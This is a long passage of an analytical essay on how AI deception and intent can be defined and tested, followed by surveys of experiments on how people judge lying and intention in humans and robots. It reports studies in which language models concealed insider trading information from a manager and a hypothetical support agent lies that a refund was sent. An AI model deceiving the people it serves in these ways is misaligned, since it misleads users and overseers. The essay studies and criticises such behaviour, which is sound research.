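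They first apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. Other researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put a coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was evidently not its aim, or at least not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its route, which suggests it intended to get them.

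Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek medical attention. They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. If the user said "apple", it kept hinting, so it had not intended to make the user say "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first, which fits the idea that agents also intend the means to their ends.

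One result was much harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, this implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. They compare this to a philosopher's story in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to murder him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the instructions all along, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

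The test can't distinguish between these explanations. This problem is general, because an intervention in a causal model changes one variable and leaves the other equations as they were, while a sentence added to a prompt can change how the language model interprets the whole situation. The GPT-4 examples were also only a handful of demonstrations, so they are better evidence of how the definition might be applied than of what GPT-4 intended.

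Yakov Shkolnikov ran a more controlled experiment for *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. He used two models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, so that he could measure how strongly each favoured an answer before it gave one. Each model played a trading agent that had used a secret tip about a merger and now had to say whether it had received non-public information. In one condition, its manager knew only what the agent reported. In the other, she already knew about the tip, so a denial couldn't mislead her. The second condition comes close to fixing her belief at what it would be after an honest answer.

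With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when Amy didn't know about the tip. This is good evidence that her knowledge affected the models' preferences, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's framing. Positively framed questions produced differences of 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, while negatively framed ones produced differences of only 8 points and 1 point. The models may also have had no intention to mislead Amy. They might have learned not to contradict what a listener already knows, which would make them deny the tip less often when she knew about it.

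Recordings of ordinary behaviour are weaker evidence still. The agents in STRATEGY and HABIT both earn 0.8 by saying "sent" and nothing by saying "not sent", so they would send the same messages to the customers described above. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for agents that act optimally on an internal model of the world. Its example is a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients. Two internal models fit everything the AI has seen but favour opposite treatments once another drug fixes the patient's blood pressure. An observer can sometimes rule out particular choices, especially if the new situation was common in the original data, but often can't predict the choice. An auditor with only chat logs may therefore be unable to predict what the support agent would do if the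 lie stopped working.

### Disputes about the model

Even with a perfect experiment, someone has to choose the model's variables, and that choice can change which outcomes count as intended. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death, but if it has a variable only for the death, she intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is "model dependent" in this way, and suggest that the simpler model is appropriate if she can't imagine hitting him without killing him.

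Someone defending the shop could make the same move by saying that the message in STRATEGY reassures customers, that reassured customers leave, and that the false belief merely accompanies the reassurance. In that model, the agent intends only the reassurance. The obvious reply is that customers feel reassured because they believe the claim. This dispute is at least about customers, so the shop could test it by trying to reassure some of them without making the claim.

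Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternatives considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare taking this job with not working, he intended both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with taking another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intended only to impress her.

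This can produce strange results in the refund case. Suppose the alternatives include "Your refund went out this morning", which is also false and would work equally well. The agent then had an equally good option even with nothing held fixed, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test finds that it intended nothing. A sensible modeller would leave out the other lie and compare the message with telling the truth or saying nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend roughly this sort of comparison, with a default action or with what society regards as the moral choice, but this brings in a standard from outside the agent.

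An agent's utility may be the hardest thing to know. Shkolnikov told his trading agent to maximise returns, which should have made it less willing to conceal the tip when concealment would lose money. In exploratory comparisons, the instruction made both models slightly more willing to conceal the tip in that case. His checks on whether the models had properly registered the payoffs also fell short, so he draws no conclusion about the role of money. Evidently, a model won't necessarily act on a goal written into its prompt.

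Researchers have changed the models to address some of these difficulties. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an "intention quotient", which measures how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it is aiming at a given outcome. Values near 1 are strong evidence of intent. This suits learned systems better than a verdict that can change with a difference of 0.2, though an investigator still has to choose which outcome to ask about.

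*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) proposes a model in which each agent can have its own picture of the world, which may be wrong, and its own beliefs about what the others believe. Multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), close relatives of causal games, usually assume that everyone knows how the game works and knows that the others know. The shop's customers, however, presumably don't know that the agent gains when they leave.

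### Can the definition do without minds?

Other researchers leave intention out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) cites Ward and colleagues for its working notion of deception but omits intent, arguing that nobody knows whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) warns that some definitions of this kind may anthropomorphise, and claims to make no assumption about beliefs. But its list of deceptive outputs includes "knowingly false information", and "knowingly" implies a belief about what is true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that strategic deception is hard to discuss without talking about mental states.

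In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (April 2026), Starace and colleagues took the more optimistic view that Ward's definition already avoids the problem. They call the definition "behavioral rather than mentalistic" and use it to decide which research belongs in a system of risk levels. Their description is accurate for belief, which Ward and colleagues define by how an agent acts, but misleading for intention. By Starace and colleagues' own summary, an outcome is intentional if guaranteeing it would make another policy "equally preferable to the agent", which depends on the agent's preferences.

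The main definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* also depends on the agent's own beliefs and utility, though it doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal mechanism. The purely behavioural version is equivalent to it only for ideally responsive agents, and Ward, Toni and Belardinelli concede that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions.

When Starace and colleagues extend the definition to algorithms, they also add a requirement that a deceptive algorithm would behave differently if the false claim were true. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's main example of a deceiver, the general in the war game, fails this requirement because he defends either way. The agent in STRATEGY could fail it too if it tells customers who can't check a refund's status that the refund has been sent, whether or not it has. An investigator would then have to look beyond the message,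 for instance at the queue of pending payments.

They make a larger change by assessing intent "at the design level", so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This makes sense for their research, in which they build deceptive game characters on purpose, but it could reverse the verdicts in the refund case. The agent in ROLE counts as deceptive if the operator built it to mislead customers, while the agent in STRATEGY may not count if it learned the trick in training without anyone designing it to deceive.

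## Experiments on whether people think machines lie and intend

People judge whether someone lied from a few facts about what that person knew and said, without needing a causal model. Researchers have tested whether people judge machines in the same way.

In one of the simplest experiments, Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, wrote a story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says that she is not in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced AI-driven robot that could make its own decisions. Kneer also varied whether the statement was true. Mary was either in her office or out on errands without Ken's knowledge. In the second version, Ken, like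 Sartre's prisoner, says something true that he believes is false.

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and kept the 333 who passed checks on attention, comprehension and native language. These participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether Ken lied, intended to deceive the guest, and actually deceived him or her. They also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7.

When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it happened to be true, 75% said that the human lied and 64% said that the robot did, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. Their answers about actual deception depended much more on whether the statement was true. Nearly everyone said that Ken deceived the guest if Mary was in the hotel, but fewer than 20% said so if she had left. Most participants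 evidently thought, at least in this case, that someone can lie with a true statement but can't deceive with one, which agrees with the traditional definitions.

Kneer concluded that, in this setting, people apply the concept of lying to artificial agents just as they do to humans. The answers about intention fit this conclusion less well. His regression implies that when the statement was false, about 85% thought the robot intended to deceive and 83% thought the human did. When it was true, the figures were about 78% for the robot and 97% for the human, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, people were more likely to think the human intended to deceive when his statement turned out to be true, so I wouldn't rely much on this difference until someone has replicated it.

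The story also takes for granted much of what is disputed about real systems. In it, the robot knows Mary's habits and thinks she is in her office, so participants who accept the story have already accepted a robot with something like beliefs. In the refund case, the closest match is STRATEGY, but a customer there sees only the message and isn't told what the agent thinks.

### Knowing about harm and wanting it

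In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) used a story about a harmful side effect. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't, and either many people fall ill or nobody does, depending on the weather. Each of the 513 participants in the final sample read one of the 12 versions.

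When the story said Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants agreed that he knew, whatever kind of agent he was, but they still tended to disagree that he wanted to pollute the groundwater. They apparently distinguished a foreseen side effect from an aim, for the robot as well as the human. Stuart and Kneer asked about wanting, not intending, so the result is only indirect evidence about intent.

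Participants blamed Jarvis more for knowing about the risk. They blamed the human and the company about equally, and the robot generally somewhat less. They also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human to hold responsible. This is plausible, but the evidence for the pattern is weak, since the difference was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

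### Three kinds of robot deception

John Danaher distinguished three ways a robot might deceive people. It can mislead them about the outside world, conceal an ability or internal state it has, or seem to have one it lacks. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) used one story for each type. Each of 498 participants read one story and said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive and how much they approved of it.

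| What the robot did | Deceptive: yes / no / not sure | Mean approval (−100 to 100) | Share who thought nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease, that her dead husband would be home soon | 93 / 38 / 38 | 23 | 79% |
| Cleaned a holiday rental while secretly recording video | 117 / 12 / 32 | −75 | 20% |
| Complained to a co-worker that it would be sore after carrying a couch | 92 / 36 / 38 | −39 | 75% |

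Only 55% called the behaviour of Maria's robot deceptive, although in the story the robot knows her husband is dead. In the hotel experiment, nearly everyone thought the false statement had deceived the guest. This difference could be because Rosero and colleagues allowed participants to answer "not sure", or because the lie to Maria was a kind one. Their study had no version with a human carer, so it can't show whether people judge a robot's kind lie differently from a person's.

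Participants rated Maria's robot and the complaining robot about equally deceptive (means of 62 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100), but they approved of the first and disapproved of the second. This suggests they weren't using "deceptive" simply to express disapproval. If a company tells the public that its product is "deceptive" in some respect, people therefore still need to be told how objectionable the deception is.

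The cleaning robot got the highest deceptiveness rating, 78, even though its story never mentions what the robot knows or wants. Most participants who read the story also accused someone else, and 111 of the 161 named the property's owner or manager. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people will call a machine's behaviour deceptive when they think a human behind it is the deceiver, as in ROLE.

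### False answers from chatbots

People judging a real chatbot aren't told what it thinks. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. They studied what Simone Natale calls "banal" deception, in which people come to believe something false because of their own biases and the setting in which they use a technology, even if the system has no goal of misleading them.

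The most common problems participants reported were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (42%), which they encountered most often in research. Zhan and colleagues drew up the list of categories themselves and classed everything on it as deceptive, so these figures don't mean that about half of the participants thought ChatGPT had deceived them in the ordinary sense. Someone who gets last year's opening hours from a chatbot, a case like ERROR, might well call it a mistake.

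A survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used more neutral wording, asking how often people had received "false or inaccurate" responses from chatbots in the past 30 days. 81% said they had received at least some. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both cover experiences that people might call either errors or deception. Neither figure measures how many people would choose the word "deception" unprompted.

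Participants in the ChatGPT study held developers and hosting platforms responsible for its misleading output, and users to a lesser extent. In the interviews, some people said they trusted ChatGPT less after noticing inaccuracies, while others came to trust it more as they discovered its advantages. Participants could have reacted in these ways because they saw ChatGPT as an unreliable source, without thinking of it as a liar.

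### What people mean by their answers

Someone who says a chatbot lied to her may mean it literally, may be speaking loosely because no better word comes to mind, or may really be accusing the company that made it.

We often speak loosely about machines. The Blog of the APA's *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024) gives the example of swearing at a broken appliance as though it were malicious, without believing that it is. Treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires can also be a convenient way to predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. A driver may say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes because its indicator is on, and listeners will understand what the driver means.

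Stuart and Kneer tested whether people speak literally or loosely when they say a robot knows something. After the main questions, participants rated how far they agreed with four statements shown on one screen: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he "knew" it (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If participants had only been speaking loosely about the robot, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings more strongly for the robot than for the human. They showed no clear difference of this kind, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people really ascribe knowledge to robots.

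That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Participants rated each statement separately, so they could agree with all four. The wording also made little difference for the human employee, who knew about the pollution in the ordinary sense. If participants had taken the quotation marks to mean "not really", they should have objected to them in his case, so many may have ignored the marks or read them as emphasis. They were just as willing to say that a company knew, which suggests that people can say something literally knows without meaning that it has anything like a human mind. The test also covered only knowledge, and the results could differ for intentions.

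Other evidence suggests that at least some people are speaking loosely when they attribute mental states to machines. Stuart and Kneer describe work by Jaime Banks in which participants attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved alike, but about 60% said no when asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind. *The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 article, cites a review that found users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge don't have them.

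People don't always attribute desires and intentions to machines. Kneer mentions an experiment in which participants were unwilling to say that an artificial agent wanted to make a painting or made one intentionally, even when they accepted the result as art. People may attribute intentions more readily when a machine misleads or endangers someone. If so, a study of one kind of case is a poor guide to what people think about machines in general.

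Researchers can more easily find out whether people are thinking of the company, by asking who was responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), participants judged "dark patterns", designs that steer users to benefit a business at the users' expense. When a language model simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 blamed the model and 2 blamed the user. Rosero and colleagues also asked participants how they would justify each robot's behaviour. Of the 166 people who read about the complaining co-worker, 46 mentioned its programming or said that a robot can't deceive, compared with 14 of the 169 who read about Maria.

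*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses questions that separate the system from its makers. One set defines "AI system" as the system's behaviour alone, not the intentions of its developers or operators. In another, participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the system by responsibility, for example when a student copies a wrong answer from an AI system into his homework. The disadvantage of a ranking is that participants must place the system somewhere, even if they think it can't be responsible for anything.

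A more direct experiment could use the refund case. Participants would read HABIT or STRATEGY and say separately whether the agent lied and whether the shop did. Participants who said the agent lied would then choose between "it really lied" and "it gave a false answer, and 'lied' is just a way of putting it". This forced choice would avoid the main weakness of the quotation-mark test.

### Labels, legal terms and advertising

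What people say is the right evidence for some practical purposes. A company that wants to warn customers about its chatbot needs to know how they will understand the warning, and it can test the wording without knowing what happens inside the chatbot. If a regulator writes a rule for the public about systems that "lie" or "deceive", the hotel experiment is a reason to expect readers to treat those words differently.

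*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants saw a label saying that they would be talking to an AI, some saw a disclosure of persuasive intent, and a control group saw neither. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. People could have learned very little from the AI label, since 98% of the control group recognised that they were talking to a chatbot without it. Almost 30% of the control group also remembered seeing an AI label, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people what warnings they have read.

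Labels can also make people think worse of the company. Some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* thought a company was using its disclaimers to deflect blame.

These experiments can't establish whether a chatbot has an intention. As *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) explains, when John says that a robot has some mental state, his answer is evidence about what he believes. The robot may have no such state. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that the public's attributions often diverge from expert opinion. Experts can also be wrong, but a larger survey of the public wouldn't show which side was right.

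Public opinion can also change quickly. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three short videos or no video. One video explained how language models predict the next word, one presented them as tools for everyday tasks, and one presented them as companions that might be able to connect with people. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities, including the ability to have intentions. The researchers preregistered their analysis.

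The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The averages were 5.00 versus 4.47 for cognitive capacities and 2.15 versus 1.62 for emotional ones. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned. The other two videos had no clear effect on these ratings, so explaining that a model only predicts words did not make people think it had less of a mind.

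Nine months later, the companion video had a similar effect on a new sample of 604 people, though participants rated cognitive capacities lower overall than in the first study. Among people who saw the companion video, ratings were even lower if they had first used a model's answers to help them answer factual questions. The videos made little difference to how much people relied on those answers. Participants gave the same answer as the model about 75% of the time, but those who saw the video about word prediction were more cautious when the model contradicted itself.

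These shifts are modest, and not every attempt to produce one has worked. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and found that the framing had no effect on the mental capacities they ascribed to the models. Participants in the companion study also weren't asked whether they thought a chatbot had lied. But its videos lasted less than five minutes, and years of company advertising might have a larger effect.

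This is a problem for any standard that defines AI deception or intent by how the public uses the words. The companies it covers could change what the standard means by advertising their products differently, without changing the products themselves. This might even benefit them. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, found that the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed the humans responsible for it. If a shop presented its AI support agent as a friendly companion, customers might be more likely to say that the agent had lied to them about a refund, and less likely to blame the shop.

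## How much judgments about lying and intention vary

A standard that follows ordinary usage works only if ordinary usage is fairly uniform. A company that sells one chatbot in many countries should worry if people in different cultures judge the same behaviour differently. A court should worry if jurors from one town disagree, or if a juror's answer depends on how the judge words the question. Researchers have found all three kinds of variation in judgments about lying and intention, in differing degrees, and they disagree about how much it matters.

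### Lying by degrees

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that people apply the word "lie" by comparing cases with a typical example, or prototype. In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. A statement with only one or two of these elements can still be a lie, but a less typical one.

Coleman and Kay tested this with eight short stories, including the one about Mary and her ex-boyfriend Valentino. Each story had a different combination of the elements. Readers said whether the character had lied, and how sure they were that other people would agree. Coleman and Kay combined the two answers into a score from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie). They found that English-speaking readers gave most weight to whether the character believed her statement was false.

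*Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) describes several replications. Arabic speakers in Mecca and Spanish speakers in Ecuador and Madrid also gave most weight to belief. A Hungarian study reported that intention mattered most, but Adha reanalysed its results and concluded that belief mattered most there too.

Indonesian speakers answered differently. Adha showed translated versions of the stories to 120 people online, using the word *bohong* for "lie", and kept the responses of the 102 who gave the expected answers to the most obvious lie and the most obvious truth.

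| Story | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man denies eating a cake that he ate | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.89 |
| A guest politely praises a dismal dinner | Yes | Yes | No | 5.25 |
| A boy hides a trip to play video games by saying he will pass a shop, which has in fact moved | Yes | No | Yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse confuses two patients' operations | Yes | No | No | 4.59 |
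| A girl pretends to be ill to avoid a test, and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | Yes | 3.27 |
| A woman avoids a question about her ex-boyfriend with a true remark | No | No | Yes | 3.22 |
| A man with a football ticket calls in sick, and turns out to be ill | No | Yes | No | 1.63 |
| A chess player truthfully says who moved a piece | No | No | No | 1.24 |

Comparing pairs of stories that differ in only one element shows roughly how much that element mattered. On average, factual falsity added 3.1 points, an intention to deceive added 1.4, and the speaker's belief that the statement was false added 0.7. Indonesian readers gave the nurse's mistake 4.59, whereas American, Arab and Hungarian readers had given it between 1.94 and 2.97. Adha concludes that factual falsity matters most to Indonesians and that belief may not be part of their concept of lying.

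The respondents' comments make that last claim doubtful. One said the nurse had lied because "she pretended she knew the answer but she did not". This respondent seems to have thought the nurse was bluffing, which is close to what Carson and Shiffrin count as lying, rather than making an honest mistake. Belief also made a difference of 1.8 points between the cake and video game stories, which both contain the other two elements.

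The averages also don't show how much individuals disagreed. A score near the middle can come from two confident groups as well as from general uncertainty. If 60% of readers had been very sure that the nurse lied and 40% very sure that she didn't, her average would have been 4.6, almost exactly what Adha found.

Still, Indonesian may not be the only exception, since Adha cites similar findings about speakers of two Mayan languages, Tzeltal and Mopan. The word *bohong* may also have a wider meaning than "lie" and cover some statements that English speakers would only call untrue. Either way, a company can't assume that a warning about chatbots that "lie" will mean the same thing in translation. The support agent in ERROR is in much the same position as the nurse, so Indonesian customers might be more likely than American ones to say that it lied.

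### Whether a lie must be false

Even among English speakers, it is disputed how much it matters whether a statement is actually false. Angelo and John Turri argued in 2015 that a lie, in the ordinary sense of the word, has to be false. On their view, someone who says something true while believing it false only thinks she is lying. If they are right, Sartre's prisoner didn't lie, and the traditional definition doesn't match ordinary usage.

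Studies that ask "Did the speaker lie?" and offer only "yes" and "no" support the traditional definition. In the hotel experiment described earlier, for example, most participants said that the receptionist lied even when his statement happened to be true. Defenders of the falsity requirement object that participants may be answering from the speaker's perspective, and may mean only that he lied as far as he was aware. Someone halfway through a detective novel may similarly say that the inspector "knows" the butler did it, meaning only that the inspector is sure. Researchers can try to prevent such answers by offering an option such as "he only thought he was lying", and studies with such safeguards seemed to support the falsity requirement.

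Alex Wiegmann challenged those results with three new experiments in *Does lying require objective falsity?* (2023). He concluded that other researchers had misinterpreted the earlier results, and that lying in the ordinary sense does not require falsity. An extra answer option could mislead researchers. Suppose a man in a story means to mislead someone but accidentally tells the truth, and participants can choose "he tried to lie but failed". Some may choose it because it sums up the story, including the unexpected outcome, or because they take "failed" to mean that nobody was misled.

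The simpler evidence supports Wiegmann's view, and most philosophers share it. But falsity may make some difference. In the hotel experiment, 92% of participants said that the human receptionist lied when his statement was false, but only 75% said so when it was true. Coleman and Kay's account can explain this difference, because a false statement is closer to the typical lie. A strict definition makes the difference harder to explain, and it also implies that a quarter of the participants were mistaken about a common English word.

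This matters for testing. Suppose the agent in STRATEGY tells a customer that her refund has been sent, expecting this to be false, but an employee has just sent it. The statement would pass a test that checks it against the payment records, but most English speakers would probably say that the agent lied, if they accepted that it had beliefs at all.

### Lying by asking a question

Changing the answer options doesn't always change the result. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) studied people's judgments about insincere questions. In their example, Harry knows that John doesn't own a Mercedes but asks Rosa, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" The question presupposes that John owns one, and Rosa will probably believe it. Andreas Stokke holds that such questions can mislead but can't be lies, because a question doesn't say that anything is the case.

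Ordinary speakers disagreed. In the first of four experiments, Viebahn and colleagues asked participants about eight questions of this kind, with some answering yes or no and others using a seven-point scale. Participants judged the questions to be lies, even in a condition where they could also say that the speaker had misled or deceived the listener and so did not have to choose "lied" for lack of a better word.

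One possible explanation was that people call any kind of trickery a lie. To test this, the second experiment included clear examples of misleading and deceiving. Participants distinguished lies from misleading or deceptive behaviour, and they grouped the insincere questions with the lies. In the third experiment, participants rated plain statements such as "John owns a Mercedes" as only slightly clearer lies than the matching questions. In the fourth, participants judged that commands and exclamations can be lies too, such as "What a nice Mercedes John owns!"

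Stokke had defended his view partly by appealing to what "any competent judge" would say about certain cases, so the survey corrects part of his argument. However, the participants were all native English speakers, so the results may not hold in other languages. The results also suggest that any test of chatbots that checks only statements has a gap. An agent that asks "Did you know that your refund has been sent?" has made no statement, but it has still told the customer that the refund has been sent.

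### Harming and helping on purpose

The best-known experiment on intention is about a company chairman. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people one of two stories in which the chairman makes a decision in order to increase profits. He foresees that it will also affect the environment, which he doesn't care about. When the decision harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but only 23% said he had helped it intentionally when the decision helped. This difference is known as the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

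It has held up well in repeated tests. Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017), in *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, cite studies that found it with other stories and with related words, including "knew", "decided" and "desired". It also appears in young children. In one study, a boy called Andy brings home a frog, knowing that this will make his friend Janine either happy or upset, and not caring which. Most three-year-olds said that Andy cared, even after the experimenters had told them that he didn't. Four-year-olds understood that he didn't care, and they were more likely to say that he upset Janine intentionally than that he made her happy intentionally.

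If moral judgment shapes who counts as acting intentionally, then intent can't serve as a fully independent reason for blame. A juror is supposed to decide what the defendant intended before deciding how much to blame him, but may partly infer the intention from the harm. Two agents with the same aims and knowledge could differ in whether they acted intentionally only because one's action had a harmful side effect and the other's had a helpful one. The formal tests of intent described earlier don't allow this. Under those tests, the customer's false belief in HABIT is an unintended side effect, but people who heard that the agent had the correct records and that the customer lost money might well say the agent misled her intentionally.

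Knobe has argued that the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. Blame may instead distort how people apply a nonmoral concept. The experiment can't show which view is right. It shows that the kind of side effect affects judgments of intention, but not that participants first reached a moral verdict and then inferred the intention. Rakoczy and colleagues reported in 2015 that the effect in children isn't specific to outcomes with moral significance.

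The wording of the question may also matter. In the fertiliser story described earlier, participants tended to deny that Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, even when he knew he would. Researchers surveying people about an AI system's aims should probably ask what the system was trying to achieve, not just whether it did something "intentionally".

### A reversal in Samoa

Robbins, Shepard and Rochat tested whether the effect is universal. They rewrote the chairman story as a decision about farming, made by a chief executive or, in places with village chiefs, by a High Chief. Their first experiment had 348 participants in the United States, Mexico, South Korea, Honduras, Costa Rica, Samoa and Vanuatu. Most groups showed the usual pattern of calling the harm intentional more often than the help, though in three of them the difference was not statistically significant. All 16 workers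 on a coffee plantation in Chiapas, Mexico, said that the harm was intentional and the help was not. In Samoa, people were significantly more likely to call the help intentional than the harm. Participants in Vanuatu showed a weaker tendency in the same direction (p = 0.096).

Many people in Samoa and Vanuatu read both stories, so Robbins and colleagues could also compare each person's two answers. About half of those in Samoa and 58% of those in Vanuatu gave the same answer to both. Among those whose answers differed, only 27% in Samoa and 36% in Vanuatu differed in the direction Knobe found. In each place, therefore, only about one participant in seven showed Knobe's pattern, but no other single pattern replaced it.

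In a follow-up experiment, some participants in Samoa and Vanuatu read about a commoner instead of a High Chief. Knobe emphasises in *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups* that these participants were much less likely to call the help intentional. He concludes that people there show special deference to chiefs but apply much the same criteria for intentional action as everyone else.

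That explains the Samoan result well, but the explanation may not be complete. The villagers in Costa Rica also read about a High Chief, and they leaned towards the usual pattern. A separate study comparing Americans with people in India found a reversal in India too, although an earlier study of 61 Hindi-speaking students at American universities had found the usual effect. Still, the follow-up shows that judgments of intention can depend on who is acting, so people may not judge a chatbot as they judge a chairman.

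Cultures also differ in how much intention matters in moral judgments. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* compared moral judgments in eight traditional societies and two Western ones. In some cases, a person's intentions made no difference to how people judged the action. People in such a society might agree with Americans about what someone intended and still think it irrelevant to whether she did wrong.

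### The argument over method

Classical analysis relies on intuitions about cases, and Edouard Machery and other critics argue that variation in those intuitions undermines it. If judgments depend on a philosopher's culture or on the order in which she reads the cases, she needs some reason to think that her own are the reliable ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on experimental philosophy explains that philosophers call this a "negative" project because it attacks a method without trying to answer the original philosophical question.

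Knobe, by contrast, thinks philosophical intuitions differ little between demographic groups. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), he cited 30 studies, by 91 researchers and with 12,696 participants in total, in which intuitions were similar across cultures, genders or ages. Several of the studies had failed to replicate famous early reports of differences.

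*Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery, 2021) accused Knobe of cherry-picking. It listed 100 studies by 205 researchers that reported differences, ten of them about the side-effect effect. The studies had over 40 million participants in total, almost all from one study, but more than 93,000 remain without the three largest. The paper also noted that the failed replications all concerned studies from two provocative papers, while nobody seemed to have tried to replicate the cross-cultural and developmental studies that Knobe relied on.

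Comparing the two totals doesn't show how common differences are, because each side chose studies by their results. Stich and Machery included only studies that reported a difference, and they didn't list how large the differences were. One study appears on both lists, although its title begins "No cross-cultural differences". Stich and Machery's list also includes differences associated with personality and style of thinking, which Knobe had not been discussing. Some studies linked the side-effect effect to personality, and another linked it to scores on a test of whether people check their first answer.

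Stich and Machery are more persuasive about philosophers. They cite two experiments by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who asked hundreds of academics and members of the public whether characters in stories knew something. The philosophers' answers differed sharply from those of both the other academics and the public. Knobe conceded the point. Classical analysis has a serious problem if the people who rely on their own intuitions have unusual intuitions.

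In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), Knobe also accepted that intuitions vary with personality and style of thinking, but he argued that critics confuse disagreement with instability. When researchers asked people around the world whether anyone could have free will if earlier events determined everything, 47% said yes and 53% said no, and the split was similar in every region. At least 47% of them must be wrong, but where they live doesn't explain the error.

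Another of his examples is a puzzle about names. John knows of the mathematician Gödel only as the man who proved a certain theorem, but in the story someone else proved it and Gödel stole the credit. The puzzle is whether John means the thief or the true discoverer when he says "Gödel". An early study suggested a large difference between Western and Asian participants. Across all the later studies of this and similar puzzles, 56% of Western answers and 45% of Asian answers favoured the view on which John means the thief. The cultures do differ, but there is much more disagreement within each culture than between them.

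It isn't clear how far this applies to lying, which was not among the topics Knobe listed in 2019. He later suggested that intuitions may be stable on obscure questions that nobody discusses with children, and may vary more on morality and religion, which parents do discuss. Parents everywhere presumably talk to their children about lying, so by Knobe's reasoning we might expect cultures to differ on it, which makes the Indonesian results less surprising.

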